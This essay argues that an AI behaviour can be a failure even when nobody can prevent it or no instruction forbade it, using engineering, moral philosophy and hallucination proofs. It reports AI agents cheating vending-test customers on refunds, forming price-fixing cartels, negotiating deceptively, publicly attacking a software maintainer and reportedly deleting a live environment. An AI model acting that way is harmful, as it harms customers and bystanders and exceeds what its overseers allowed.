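# Whether an AI behaviour is a failure, and whether it could have been prevented: two questions confused in alignment debates

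## The argument, and the separate questions inside it

People arguing about AI systems often confuse whether a behaviour is a failure with whether anyone could have prevented it. For example, a system states something false, or breaks into a computer it should not have accessed. Someone replies that nobody knows how to stop such systems from doing this, or that nobody told this one not to, and concludes that nothing went wrong. People make versions of this argument about chatbots that state falsehoods, AI systems that cheat on tasks or flatter their users, and systems that attack outsiders during security tests. Some people who seem to make this argument are only making a claim about what caused the behaviour, and that claim may well be correct.

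A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The prompt is the text a model receives as input. A company that deploys a model usually puts standing instructions, called the system prompt, before anything the user writes. Developers also train models with a reward function, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes as a rule that assigns positive or negative rewards to outcomes. The training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as an email account or a command line, over many steps to carry out a task. Some agents already act with little supervision. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, describes an agent that published a personal attack on a maintainer of a software library who had rejected the agent's code. An evaluation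 is a test of how a model behaves under controlled conditions.

### Two arguments with a premise missing

Andon Labs runs an evaluation called Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending machine business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent spends a simulated year ordering stock, setting prices, haggling with suppliers and dealing with refund demands, and is scored on the money it holds at the end. In February 2026, Radio Royal carried a Sky News report on how Claude Opus 4.6 had handled the test. The model saved hundreds of dollars by avoiding refunds and formed a price-fixing cartel with rival machines run by other AI models. The report attributes this to the model's instructions, which told it to do whatever it takes, and says "It followed the instructions," but still treats the behaviour as worrying. A reader can easily go further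 and conclude that a model which follows its instructions has not misbehaved.

That step is one of two common inferences. The "cannot be prevented" argument, with its unstated premise written in, runs:

1. No one can stop systems of this kind from doing B.
2. (Unstated) A behaviour is a failure only if someone can stop it.
3. So B is not a failure.

The "was not forbidden" argument runs:

1. No instruction ruled out B, or B is what the instructions asked for.
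2. (Unstated) A behaviour is a failure only if it breaks an instruction.
3. So B is not a failure.

Without the unstated premise neither conclusion follows. With it both arguments are valid, and everything depends on whether the premise is true.

If a behaviour were a failure only when someone could stop it, inventing a remedy would create failures. A chatbot's false answer that nobody can stop today would become a failure only once a laboratory found the fix.

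Software developers routinely separate the question of whether something is a bug from the question of whether it can be prevented. Bugzilla, a system for tracking bug reports, lets them close a report as INVALID or WONTFIX. INVALID means that the problem "is not a bug", according to the official description that tristor cites in *INVALID resolution is not descriptive of its actual function*, a complaint about the label's name. *Bug Status WONTFIX*, guidance from openSUSE, a project that maintains a version of Linux, explains that WONTFIX is for valid bugs that nobody will ever fix. There may be no solution, the work may cost too much, the fix may make the software too complex to maintain, or the bug may be in another team's program. These reasons all concern preventability, and the report still describes a valid bug whichever one applies.

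The premise behind the "was not forbidden" argument has the odd consequence that no instruction could ever be incomplete. *The AI Risk Spectrum* repeats an example from Wooldridge in which someone asks an AI to design a rail network where trains don't crash, and it stops all the trains. No instruction ruled that out, so by this premise the design is a success.

Vending-Bench provides another kind of evidence, because different models behave differently on the same test. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely stopped the deceptive negotiating of earlier versions, but that a later model, Claude Fable 5, resumed it. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 competed with both models, it never accepted an invitation to fix prices and finished ahead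 of Fable 5. These samples are small, but they are enough to show that an instruction to make money does not determine how a model goes about it.

Two weaker premises are easier to believe. One is that no one is to blame for what no one could prevent, an idea that philosophers discuss under the principle that "ought" implies "can". The other is that a model that obeys a bad instruction is less at fault than the person who wrote it. Both may be true, but they support conclusions about blame, not the conclusion of the arguments above that there was no failure.

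### Four questions and one worked example

Four questions are tangled up here:

- Desirability: is the behaviour good or bad, and by whose standard?
- Preventability: could someone stop it or make it rarer, and if so who, at what cost and by what date?
- Attribution: what caused it, and who answers for it?
- Response: what should people do about it now?

Infections that patients catch in hospital are a good test case because most of the relevant figures are available. The World Health Organization's (WHO) *Global report on infection prevention and control* finds that 7 in every 100 acute-care patients in high-income countries acquire at least one such infection during their stay, compared with 15 in low- and middle-income countries. On average, one in ten affected patients dies of the infection. Good hand hygiene and other cost-effective practices could prevent 70% of these infections, according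 to WHO (2022). The figures below apply these rates to 1,000 patients and assume that the average death rate holds in both groups.

| Per 1,000 acute-care patients | High-income countries | Low- and middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Patients infected | 70 | 150 |
| Deaths from infection | 7 | 15 |
| Infections that good practice could prevent | 49 | 105 |
| Infections that would remain | 21 | 45 |

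Desirability is easy to settle because, by the standard of the patient's health, all 70 infections are bad. The 21 that would remain are as bad as the 49 that could be prevented, but the "cannot be prevented" argument would not count those 21 as things that went wrong.

The share of infections that hospitals can prevent varies more than the single figure of 70% suggests. *Bundle care approach to reduce device associated infections in post-living-donor-liver transplantation* cites a systematic review whose estimates ranged from 10% to 70%, depending on the setting and on how common infections were to begin with. In the paper's own transplant unit in Egypt, a fixed set of precautions more than halved infections from devices such as catheters and ventilators. *Reduction of Health Care-Associated Infections (HAIs) with Antimicrobial Inorganic Nanoparticles* argues that even if hospitals could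 prevent every infection, doing so might not be best for society, because the last few may cost more to prevent than society gains.

The estimates also change over time. *Preventable proportion of intubation-associated pneumonia* reports the SENIC project's 1975 estimate that surveillance and control programmes could prevent 22% of hospital pneumonia. A later estimate for patients on ventilators is 55%, though the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different groups of patients. Getting better at preventing pneumonia does not make it a worse illness to catch.

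Many hospitals had not put the recommended measures in place, so they are answerable for some of the infections. It is not possible to tell which ones, because nothing about a single infection shows whether clean hands would have prevented it. A hospital's infection rate is more informative than any one case, and *Preventing and Controlling Healthcare-Associated Infections* treats such infections as an indicator of the quality of care on the grounds that most are preventable. Preventability is therefore relevant here to judging the hospital rather than the individual infection.

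The first response to healthcare-associated infections is to apply the known preventive measures. *WHO Cites Slow Progress in Preventing Healthcare-Associated Infections* (2024), in the trade magazine CMM, reports that 71% of countries had an active infection prevention programme but only 6% met all of WHO's minimum requirements, against a target of more than 90% by 2030. The infections that would still occur under full compliance call for research instead, and there would be little reason to fund that research if doctors had stopped counting those infections as failures.

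AI cases are harder than this one in at least one way, because people disagree about the standard. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 across six runs in a later round of the vending test. That might please an owner who cares only about the balance, but it would not please a customer with a faulty purchase. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, holds that one can't ask whether a system is aligned in the abstract, only whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up for it. A system may serve its developers or owners perfectly at the expense of the people it affects. Findings about what engineers can prevent will not resolve this disagreement about what is desirable.

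### What engineers mean by failure

The standard engineering vocabulary for failure comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A system's function is what people intend it to do, and a specification describes that function. A failure is an event in which the system's service deviates from correct service, meaning service that implements the function. This definition mentions neither preventability nor blame. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

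If a cosmic ray hits a memory chip in a bank's computer and changes one digit of a stored balance, the strike is the fault and the wrong digit is the error. The failure comes when the bank sends the customer a statement showing the wrong balance. If the computer overwrites the digit before then, there has been a fault and an error but no failure. The taxonomy classes the strike as a natural fault because no human caused it, but sending the wrong statement is still a failure.

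The taxonomy also covers systems that did what they were told. Avizienis and colleagues define failure by the system's function, not by the written description of that function, so a service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users. Such a failure reveals a specification fault, meaning that whoever wrote the description left something out or included something wrong. People may notice this only afterwards, from the consequences. Avizienis and colleagues acknowledge that failures defined this way can be "subjective and disputable", and that identifying them may take judgement.

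A defender of the "was not forbidden" argument could build on that admission by asking how anyone can say that withholding refunds departs from the vending machine's function when no rule mentions them. The question is fair, and answering it requires an argument about what the machine is for and whom it may harm. The absence of a rule leaves that argument open rather than deciding it in the model's favour.

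The taxonomy distinguishes service failures that people have agreed to tolerate from a "dependability failure", which occurs only when service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. One of its examples is the AAS, a planned replacement for the ageing air traffic control systems of the United States. The original requirement allowed complete outages of 3 seconds a year, and a new contract in 1994 allowed 5 minutes, a hundred times as long. The buyers had changed what they would tolerate, but a four-minute outage would still have been a service failure.

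One can reserve the word "failure" for departures that somebody could have prevented, but then the "cannot be prevented" argument shows only that the label does not apply. The behaviour still harms users, and that harm needs another name.

### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

AI researchers have their own terms for the gap between a description and what it is meant to describe. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) takes them from 2018 work by Ortega and Maini at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The ideal specification is what the designers want. The design specification is what they implement, such as the reward function and the training environment. The revealed specification is what the system's behaviour shows it is pursuing. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) summarises these as wishes, blueprint and behaviour.

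A system can go wrong between the wishes and the blueprint, as with the rail network whose designer forgot to say that the trains should run. It can also go wrong between the blueprint and the behaviour, as in an experiment that Shah and colleagues describe. An agent in a simulated 3D world earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and lost reward for mistakes. During training, a partner bot that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed that one too and did far worse than an agent moving at random, although it could observe the penalties it was receiving. The reward function was correct, but following the partner had earned the same reward in training as finding the right order. The researchers suggest that training with a wider range of partners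 might fix the problem, but their judgement that the agent had failed did not depend on having a fix.

To argue that a behaviour "was not forbidden" is to compare it with the blueprint. To call it a failure is to compare it with a normative target, the way a system should behave whether or not anyone can yet make it do so. That target is closer to the designers' wishes, but those can be wrong too. A vending agent built by someone who wanted to cheat customers could match its ideal specification exactly and still miss the normative target. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accordingly treats validation as a separate task, that of checking whether a specification meets the needs of "the user, developer, or society".

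Researchers can measure the two things separately. Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues (2017), also at DeepMind, built a set of small test environments in which the agent sees a reward but not a second score, the performance function, which measures compliance with the intended safe behaviour. They call it a specification problem when the two scores differ by design, and in those environments an agent can collect a high reward while doing badly on the hidden score. Schneier (2026), in *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, wants a comparable measure for commercial agents, a "Genie coefficient" that tracks whether a system does what its user meant. Schneier expects genie-like behaviour to become rarer. Measuring that decline requires counting cases as failures even when today's developers have not learned to prevent them.

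*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes G_H(π) for the expected value of a policy π, a rule for choosing actions, by the stated human objective, and G_S(π) for its value by the criterion that designers specified. A difference between G_S and G_H may not matter, because both measures could still rank every policy in the same order. The difference also doesn't show where a particular failure came from, so investigators have to trace an observed failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or some mixture of these.

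### The reverse mistake

The premise behind the "cannot be prevented" argument, that a behaviour is a failure only if someone can stop it, also supports an error in the opposite direction. It is logically the same as "if a behaviour is a failure, someone can stop it". Some people start from a technical limit and conclude that the behaviour is not a failure, while others start from an obvious failure and conclude that someone must have been able to prevent it. If they also assume that whoever could have prevented a harm is responsible for it, they conclude that someone is to blame.

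On WHO's figures, about 21 in 1,000 patients at a high-income hospital that follows every known precaution still acquire an infection. A relative who inferred negligence from one of these infections would be wrong. Hindsight makes the error tempting. Avizienis and colleagues note that designers often introduce faults through deliberate trade-offs, to keep a system fast or cheap, and recognise them as faults only after the system has failed. They leave it to a board of inquiry or a court to decide whether such a decision was incompetent, and that judgement would need evidence beyond the failure itself. For AI models, that evidence can be hard to get. CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that every added layer of training and safeguards makes it harder to identify exactly why a model behaves as it does.

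The dispute over an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025 was only about attribution. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the Financial Times had reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro decided to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected. Amazon did acknowledge an interruption to one service in one region, and it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If the newspaper's account is right, tighter permissions would have stopped the deletion. But blaming the access controls does not answer whether an agent with those permissions should have deleted the environment, which is a question about desirability.

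## When inability excuses: the principle that "ought" implies "can"

The "cannot be prevented" argument needs the premise that a behaviour is a failure only if someone can stop it. The best support for that premise comes from moral philosophy, where many people accept that no one has a duty to do the impossible. Philosophers call this the principle that "ought" implies "can". With its help, the argument becomes:

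1. A behaviour is a failure only if the system, or the people who built it, ought to have done something else.
2. They ought to have done something else only if they could have.
3. They could not have.
4. So the behaviour is not a failure.

The argument is valid as long as "ought" means the same thing in lines 1 and 2. The main dispute is whether any single meaning makes both lines true.

### The principle and its defence

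The idea is older than its English wording, and Bradley (2024), in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context*, quotes a Latin motto meaning that no one is bound to do the impossible. Philosophers usually trace the modern principle to Immanuel Kant, who wrote in the *Critique of Pure Reason* that an action to which an "ought" applies must be possible under natural conditions. But Kant also warned against working out people's duties from estimates of their powers, and proposed estimating their powers from what the moral law commands. Stern (2004), in *Does 'Ought' Imply 'Can'?*, argues that some recent philosophers use the principle to limit standards of right and wrong to what humans are capable of, and that Kant did not use it this way.

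The most systematic modern defence is by Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*. On this version, an agent who has an obligation at a given time to do something has, at that same time, both the ability and the opportunity to do it. Ability covers skills, physical capacities and knowledge. Opportunity is a situation that lets the agent use them, so a strong chess player cannot beat an opponent who refuses to play. Vranas takes the link to hold because of what the concepts mean, much as being someone's uncle implies being male. The argument has three premises:

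- If an agent has an obligation to do something, the agent has a reason to do it.
- If an agent has a reason to do something, doing it is one of the agent's potential actions.
- If doing something is one of an agent's potential actions, the agent can do it.

The last premise is true by Vranas's definition of a potential action. The argument depends mainly on the middle premise, which Vranas admits may be more controversial than the principle itself. The case for it is that denying it has strange results. If people had a reason to do whatever would be good, a parent whose baby lay in front of a train would have a reason to run faster than light. Streumer (2018) defends a similar "argument from crazy reasons".

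Bradley describes two more considerations in the principle's favour. If a gale is driving a sailor onto the French coast, the sailor cannot sensibly deliberate about whether to land in France. And if sharks would stop a swimmer from reaching a drowning man, the swimmer seems to have no duty to rescue him. It is similarly useless to tell an engineer to remove a behaviour by Friday if no known method removes it, and unfair to blame the engineer for missing the deadline.

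### The missed appointment

The best-known counterexample comes from a 1984 paper by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong. A man promises at noon to meet a friend at six. At five he goes to a cinema 65 minutes from the meeting place, so he can no longer arrive on time. If "ought" implies "can", he no longer ought to be there at six. But if he phones from the cinema at six, his friend can naturally tell him that he ought to be at the meeting place by now, even though the friend knows he can't be. The principle seems to let people escape their obligations by making themselves unable to meet them.

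Vranas replies that the obligation expires once the inability sets in, and that new obligations usually replace it, such as a duty to apologise. In one case that supports this reply, you have promised to return a friend's rare book by nine, but you left it in a distant country. At half past eight you get the chance to buy the only other copy, which your friend would like just as well. You now ought to buy it and hand it over by nine. You surely don't have a duty to hand over both copies, so the original duty must already have lapsed.

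Vranas points out that the friend's remark on the phone would sound just as natural at one minute past six, when no one could still have a duty to arrive by six. The remark must therefore express something else, either blame or a view about what would be fitting or good. Vranas also explains the blame. Suppose a man due to marry in Boston at nine boards a plane to Seattle at half past eight. When he boards, he can still reach the wedding, so he still has a duty to avoid doing anything that would make him miss it. He is to blame for boarding and for the bad consequences.

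This defence is careful, but the rare-book case works partly because a substitute exists, and Vranas claims only to have shifted the burden of proof. Vranas's concessions matter more to the "cannot be prevented" argument than whether the defence succeeds. Even on Vranas's view, the missed wedding is a bad outcome, and "ought" sometimes states what would be good without giving anyone a duty, as in the standard example, "Everyone ought to be happy."

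Vranas also imagines a person in whom a certain perfume triggers uncontrollable fits of fire-setting, and compares her during a fit to "a malfunctioning robot" to which the concept of obligation does not apply. But something without obligations can still fail, as a smoke alarm does when it stays silent in a fire.

### Judging an outcome and directing a choice

Philosophers distinguish an evaluative "ought", used to assess a state of affairs, from a directive "ought", used to tell an agent what to do. Southwood, in *Does "Ought" Imply "Feasible"?*, borrows an example from Mark Schroeder about Luckless Larry, who has lost his family, his job and his health. It seems true that Larry ought to win the lottery, in the sense that it would be just if he did. But this makes no sense as advice to Larry, because he cannot win just by deciding to.

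Defenders of the principle make the same distinction. In *Who Am I to Uphold Unrealizable Normative Claims?*, Kühler (2013) explains that Michael Zimmerman separates an "ought" that expresses an ideal, which binds nobody, from an "ought" that requires someone to act, and that only the second implies "can" on this view. Kühler thinks the distinction is too sharp, because people use their ideals to decide what to do, and he goes on to reject the principle as a claim about concepts.

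Bradley makes the distinction precise with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could go. A conversation determines which worlds are live (up for consideration) and how they rank from best to worst. An agent ought to do something if the agent does it in the best live worlds. If *B* is the set of best live worlds and *C* is the set of worlds the agent can bring about, then "ought" implies "can" in a given conversation exactly when every world in *B* is also in *C* (*B* ⊆ *C*).

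Take a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and three worlds in order of merit:

- w₁: it always gives the correct dose.
- w₂: it declines all questions about doses.
- w₃: it sometimes gives a wrong dose.

Suppose the developer can bring about w₂ or w₃, but nobody knows how to bring about w₁. The developer then has to choose between w₂ and w₃, and w₂ is better, so the developer ought to make the chatbot decline. A pharmacist assessing the chatbot's answers compares all three worlds, and the best is w₁. The pharmacist can therefore truly say that the chatbot ought to give the correct dose every time, even though nobody knows how to make it do so.

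The argument at the start fails on either reading of "ought". If "ought" is directive, line 2 is plausible but line 1 is false, because things can fail without anyone having neglected a duty. If it is evaluative, line 1 is plausible but line 2 is false. A normative target is an evaluative standard, so the principle does not limit it, even if Vranas is right about obligations.

A defender could try to extend the principle to evaluative standards. The philosopher James Griffin, whom Stern criticises, held that a norm that ignores the limits of human agents is not a norm at all. Griffin applied this even to a criterion of right and wrong that nobody is supposed to consult when deciding, because he thought a criterion permanently out of reach could play no role. Stern replies that the argument from blame supports only "blame implies can", since we can call an action wrong while holding that the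 person is not to blame for it. Stern allows that a right action may have to be a duty for some conceivable agent, but sees no reason why that agent must have human limitations.

Griffin's view has some appeal for human morality, where a standard that nobody can live by may only discourage people. It fits machines badly because, while human capacities change slowly, developers replace their models often and need a fixed standard to tell whether the replacement is better.

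### Able, but unwilling

People sometimes say they "cannot" do something when they lack the motivation rather than the ability. David Estlund (2011) gives the example of Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the road because that is easier than wrapping it and leaving it at the kerb. Bill pleads that he is too selfish to bring himself to do otherwise. By Estlund's definition he is able to, because he would very likely succeed if he tried and did not give up. Estlund concludes that Bill is still required to dispose of his rubbish properly. If selfishness cancelled requirements, the most selfish people would have the fewest duties. Estlund uses the example to challenge what he calls the "human nature constraint" (2015), the claim that a political theory is false if it makes demands that human motivation will always prevent people from meeting.

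Southwood uses "feasible" for what people can bring themselves to do, and gives unwillingness a larger role than Estlund does. In an imaginary country called Pecunia, progressive taxation would help the poor only if the middle class kept working as hard for less money, and most of them cannot bring themselves to. Ought the Pecunians to help the poor in this way? Southwood thinks "yes" and "no" are both right, because people use "ought" for different purposes:

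| Purpose of the "ought" | Must the action be feasible? | Southwood's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberating about what to do | Yes | Deliberation aims to settle what one will do by deciding, and here a decision cannot settle it |
| Advising or instructing someone | No | Bill may heed a neighbour's advice even if he would never act on his own judgement |
| Evaluating | No | The aim is to classify what would be good |
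| Holding someone to account | No | Bill can still respond to criticism, for example by compensating his neighbours |

Southwood adds that an evaluative "ought" is too weak to capture what is wrong in Pecunia. Saying that things would be better if the Pecunians worked harder leaves out that they are doing something wrong. The same is true of companies. We can show that a wrong dose is a failure by judging the chatbot's answer alone, but to show that the company did wrong in offering the chatbot, we have to judge the company's conduct.

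A company that says it can't postpone a launch because its investors would be angry may be closer to Bill than to Aurelia among the sharks. It would succeed in postponing the launch if it tried and didn't give up.

### How people use the words

Both sides appeal to what people naturally say, and researchers have tested this by asking ordinary speakers. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, observe that most defenders think the principle is true because of the concepts involved. If those defenders are right, competent speakers should hesitate to agree that someone ought to do what he cannot.

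In 2015 Wesley Buckwalter and John Turri reported eight experiments in which participants read about people who were unable to do what morality seemed to require of them. Participants repeatedly said that the obligation remained. This held for different kinds of inability, whether temporary or lasting, and whether doing nothing had serious or slight consequences. But participants' judgements of blame depended heavily on ability.

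In 2016, Vladimir Chituc and colleagues ran three experiments using a broken promise much like the one in the cinema case, varying whether the man was to blame for being unable to keep it. Most participants judged that he still ought to keep the promise when the inability was his own fault, but not when it wasn't. Participants' judgements about what he ought to do correlated with their judgements of blame, rather than of his ability. This fits Bradley's view that inability defeats the "ought" of blame except when the agent is to blame for the inability.

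In 2017, Miklos Kurthy, Holly Lawford-Smith and Paulo Sousa argued that problems in Buckwalter and Turri's design had produced the result. To show this, they ran their own studies with a revised design, and participants judged that obligation does depend on ability.

On Turri's theory, each side is partly right. According to the abstract reproduced in Bownds (2017), *How ought exceeds but implies can*, people use "ought" both to describe responsibilities and to encourage others to fulfil them. Ability limits only the encouraging use, because there is little point in urging people to do what they can't. If so, small changes in wording could push participants towards one use or the other, which might explain why the experiments conflict.

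None of this refutes Vranas outright, since people can miss an implication of their own concepts. The experiments are also about people with obligations, so they are weak evidence about software. But they show that ordinary speakers separate obligation from blame to some degree, whereas in the "cannot be prevented" argument, inability removes both.

### Grades of "cannot"

The principle depends on what "can" means. Besch (2011), in *Factualism, Normativism and the Bounds of Normativity*, lists seven senses, from logical possibility, through physical fitness and psychological capacity, to being able to act without an unacceptable burden. Someone with agoraphobia can walk to the middle of a market square in some of these senses but not others. Besch argues that deciding which kind of inability should cancel an "ought" is often itself an ethical decision.

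Claims that nobody can prevent an AI behaviour vary in the same way. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Sense of "cannot" | Example | Whose inability? | What could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logically impossible | Obeying two users who give contradictory orders | Every model's and every developer's | Nothing, except a different target |
| Impossible under a theorem's assumptions | Never stating a falsehood, under the conditions of certain proofs | That of any model meeting the assumptions | Building a system that does not meet them |
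| Impossible with present methods | Reliably translating medicine leaflets from a language with little written text | The model's and today's developers' | Research or more data |
| Too costly | Having a doctor check every medical answer | The developer's, on its current budget | More money, or another view of what is worth paying |
| Impossible without coordination | Delaying a launch without losing customers to rivals | The single developer's | An agreement or a law |

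Logical impossibility is the only grade of inability that undermines the standard itself. If a standard requires a model to obey contradictory orders from two users, no possible behaviour can meet it, so the model cannot fall short of it in any useful sense. Whoever wrote the standard has to repair it, perhaps by specifying which user takes priority.

The other grades of inability do not change the target. A theorem limits only the systems that satisfy its assumptions, so the proofs about hallucination need checking against the products people use. A limit of present methods applies only at a particular time, as with the pneumonia that hospitals could not prevent in 1975. Vranas's version of the principle ties each obligation to a time, so an excuse that is valid now can later stop being valid.

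"Too costly" is a different kind of claim because it includes a judgement about what the benefit is worth. Someone who says a doctor can't check every answer usually means the checks would cost more than they are worth. They may be right, but they have weighed patients' safety against money, and others can dispute how they weighed them.

The question of whose inability is at issue arises most sharply when agents must coordinate. Southwood cites Estlund's principle that a group can meet a standard only if its members can do what meeting it requires of them. Every company in an industry may be able to delay a launch, even though none can do so alone without losing customers. The industry then passes Estlund's test, and no member can plead that the industry lacked the ability. Passing the test does not guarantee success, since the companies still have to reach an agreement and keep it.

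People also easily mistake a model's inability for its developer's. Suppose a hospital uses a model to translate medicine leaflets, and the model mistranslates one from a language that barely appeared in its training data. The model could not have produced a correct translation. The developer could not have collected enough text that year, but it could have blocked that language or attached a warning. The hospital could have asked a human translator. These are separate claims about ability, and the leaflet is wrong regardless of which are true.

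### Declining to release the system

When a developer really cannot remove a behaviour, it can usually still decline to release the system. How far does that answer the excuse?

If a developer cannot build a chatbot that never gives a wrong dose, the principle that "ought" implies "can" may excuse it from a requirement to build one. The principle does not excuse the developer from a requirement to avoid offering patients a chatbot that gives wrong doses, because a developer that cannot build a better chatbot can still offer none.

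The student in Vranas's opening dialogue has spent the evening at the cinema and has three minutes left to hand in a paper she hasn't started. Bradley explains that she has no excuse because if an action foreseeably causes one thing, which foreseeably causes another, the agent is responsible for both. Going to the cinema left her unable to write the paper in time, and that inability led to the missing paper. Similarly, releasing the chatbot leads to wrong answers, which lead to patients taking wrong doses. Unlike the student, who caused her own inability, the developer did not create the limits of current methods. But both had a better option when they made their choice, and both could see what was likely to follow.

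The comparison is even closer for a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot take the copies back. If it later says that it can no longer stop the behaviour, its own decision caused that inability, as the bridegroom's did when he boarded the plane to Seattle.

The reply that a developer could have withheld its system depends on whether it could have foreseen the harm. A developer that tested carefully and found nothing may not be answerable for the first harms, though it is answerable for leaving the system in use once it knows about them. Withholding a system can also deprive people of its benefits. Some patients would still catch infections in a hospital that took every known precaution, but that is no reason to close hospitals. A chatbot that sometimes errs might likewise help more patients than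 it harms. Because the developer could have withheld the chatbot, it has to defend the decision to release it, but that defence may succeed.

Competition weakens the reply further. If a rival would offer a similar chatbot the next week, one developer's restraint might barely change how many patients take a wrong dose, though that developer's chatbot would not be the cause. How much this matters depends on whether people are responsible mainly for outcomes or for their own actions, which moral philosophers have not settled.

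Sometimes nobody can withdraw a system. Copies of a published model may keep circulating after its developer has closed, and by then nobody can choose to withhold it. If one of those copies gives a wrong dose, that is still a failure, so calling it a failure doesn't depend on the developer having the option to withhold the model.

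## Hallucination: "it is mathematically inevitable"

A chatbot hallucinates when it presents a plausible but false statement, such as a wrong dose, as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

People who argue that hallucination cannot be prevented, and so is not a failure, can cite published proofs. But the best-known papers containing these proofs do not conclude that hallucinations are not failures, and some of the researchers involved deny that hallucinations are inevitable.

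### A truth that defeats every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function, a procedure that a computer can carry out and that always ends with an output. The paper also assumes a ground truth function *f*, which gives the only correct output for every possible input. The model learns from examples of *f*, and it hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output is wrong for at least one input.

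The proof uses the diagonal argument, which Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and list all possible questions. Then write down a truth that contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

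| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | yes | **no** |
| Ground truth | no | no | yes |

The bottom row reverses the answers in bold, so each model is wrong at least once. The same method works for an infinite list of models. If the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of every model listed so far, each model is wrong about infinitely many questions. A single model also counts as a list, so the result covers any computable model, whatever its size, design or training data.

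The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The model is a computable function, as all real ones are.
- The truth may be any computable function.
- The model learns about the truth only from examples of inputs and correct outputs.
- The model eventually answers some question outside its training examples.

Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also say that their theorem does not apply to a model that draws on outside knowledge, for example through a search engine or a database, as popular chatbots already did at the time.

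The proof takes a model and then defines the truth as a function that the model gets wrong. This shows that each model would be wrong in some possible world, but in the real world the facts do not depend on the model. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one. This step is weak for everyday facts, since nothing in the proof shows that the function a given model gets wrong describes drug doses, capital cities or anything else a user would ask about.

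The step is stronger for problems that need more computation than a model can perform. One of the paper's examples is listing every string of *n* characters in a two-letter alphabet. For *n* = 20 there are 1,048,576 strings, and each extra character doubles the list. But a model that stops halfway through the list has not produced a plausible falsehood, so the theorem covers more than what users usually mean by hallucination.

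An error can be certain to occur on infinitely many inputs and still be very rare in use, as *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues. Similarly, infinitely many whole numbers are multiples of a billion, but only one in every billion whole numbers is.

Xu and colleagues conclude from their result that language models cannot be used to make safety-critical decisions automatically without outside aids such as databases and human control. They add that errors in decisions about human life are "very likely to be unacceptable".

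### Why good predictors invent facts

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proves a result about how often base models make errors. A base model is the product of pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Good predictors tend to be calibrated, meaning their probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. A language model is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text at that same rate, on average.

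The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which no rule allows anyone to work out, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. The reasoning has three steps:

1. Some arbitrary facts are missing from the training data but would appear in further text of the same kind. Their share of that text is close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing.
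2. A calibrated model gives at least roughly that much probability to statements it has not seen.
3. It has no way to tell which unseen statements are true, and far more of them are false, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods.

With *n* training documents, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

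Suppose there are a million documents, half the facts appear once, and there are a million possible falsehoods for every fact. A perfectly calibrated model then hallucinates at a rate of at least 0.5 − 0 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 49%. If further training raised its miscalibration to 0.5, the lower bound would fall below zero, and the theorem would no longer rule out a model that never hallucinates.

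Kalai and Vempala assume that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, contain no errors and state at most one fact each, and that the model generates text without a prompt. These simplifications mostly favour the model, so relaxing them would probably increase hallucination. Kalai and Vempala also assume that false statements far outnumber facts and that no unseen statement is much more likely than the rest. The bound depends heavily on this last condition. *Innovation* (2026) notes that if unseen statements are equally likely to be true but not equally common in text, the simplest version of the bound no longer guarantees any hallucination once the training data grow past a certain size.

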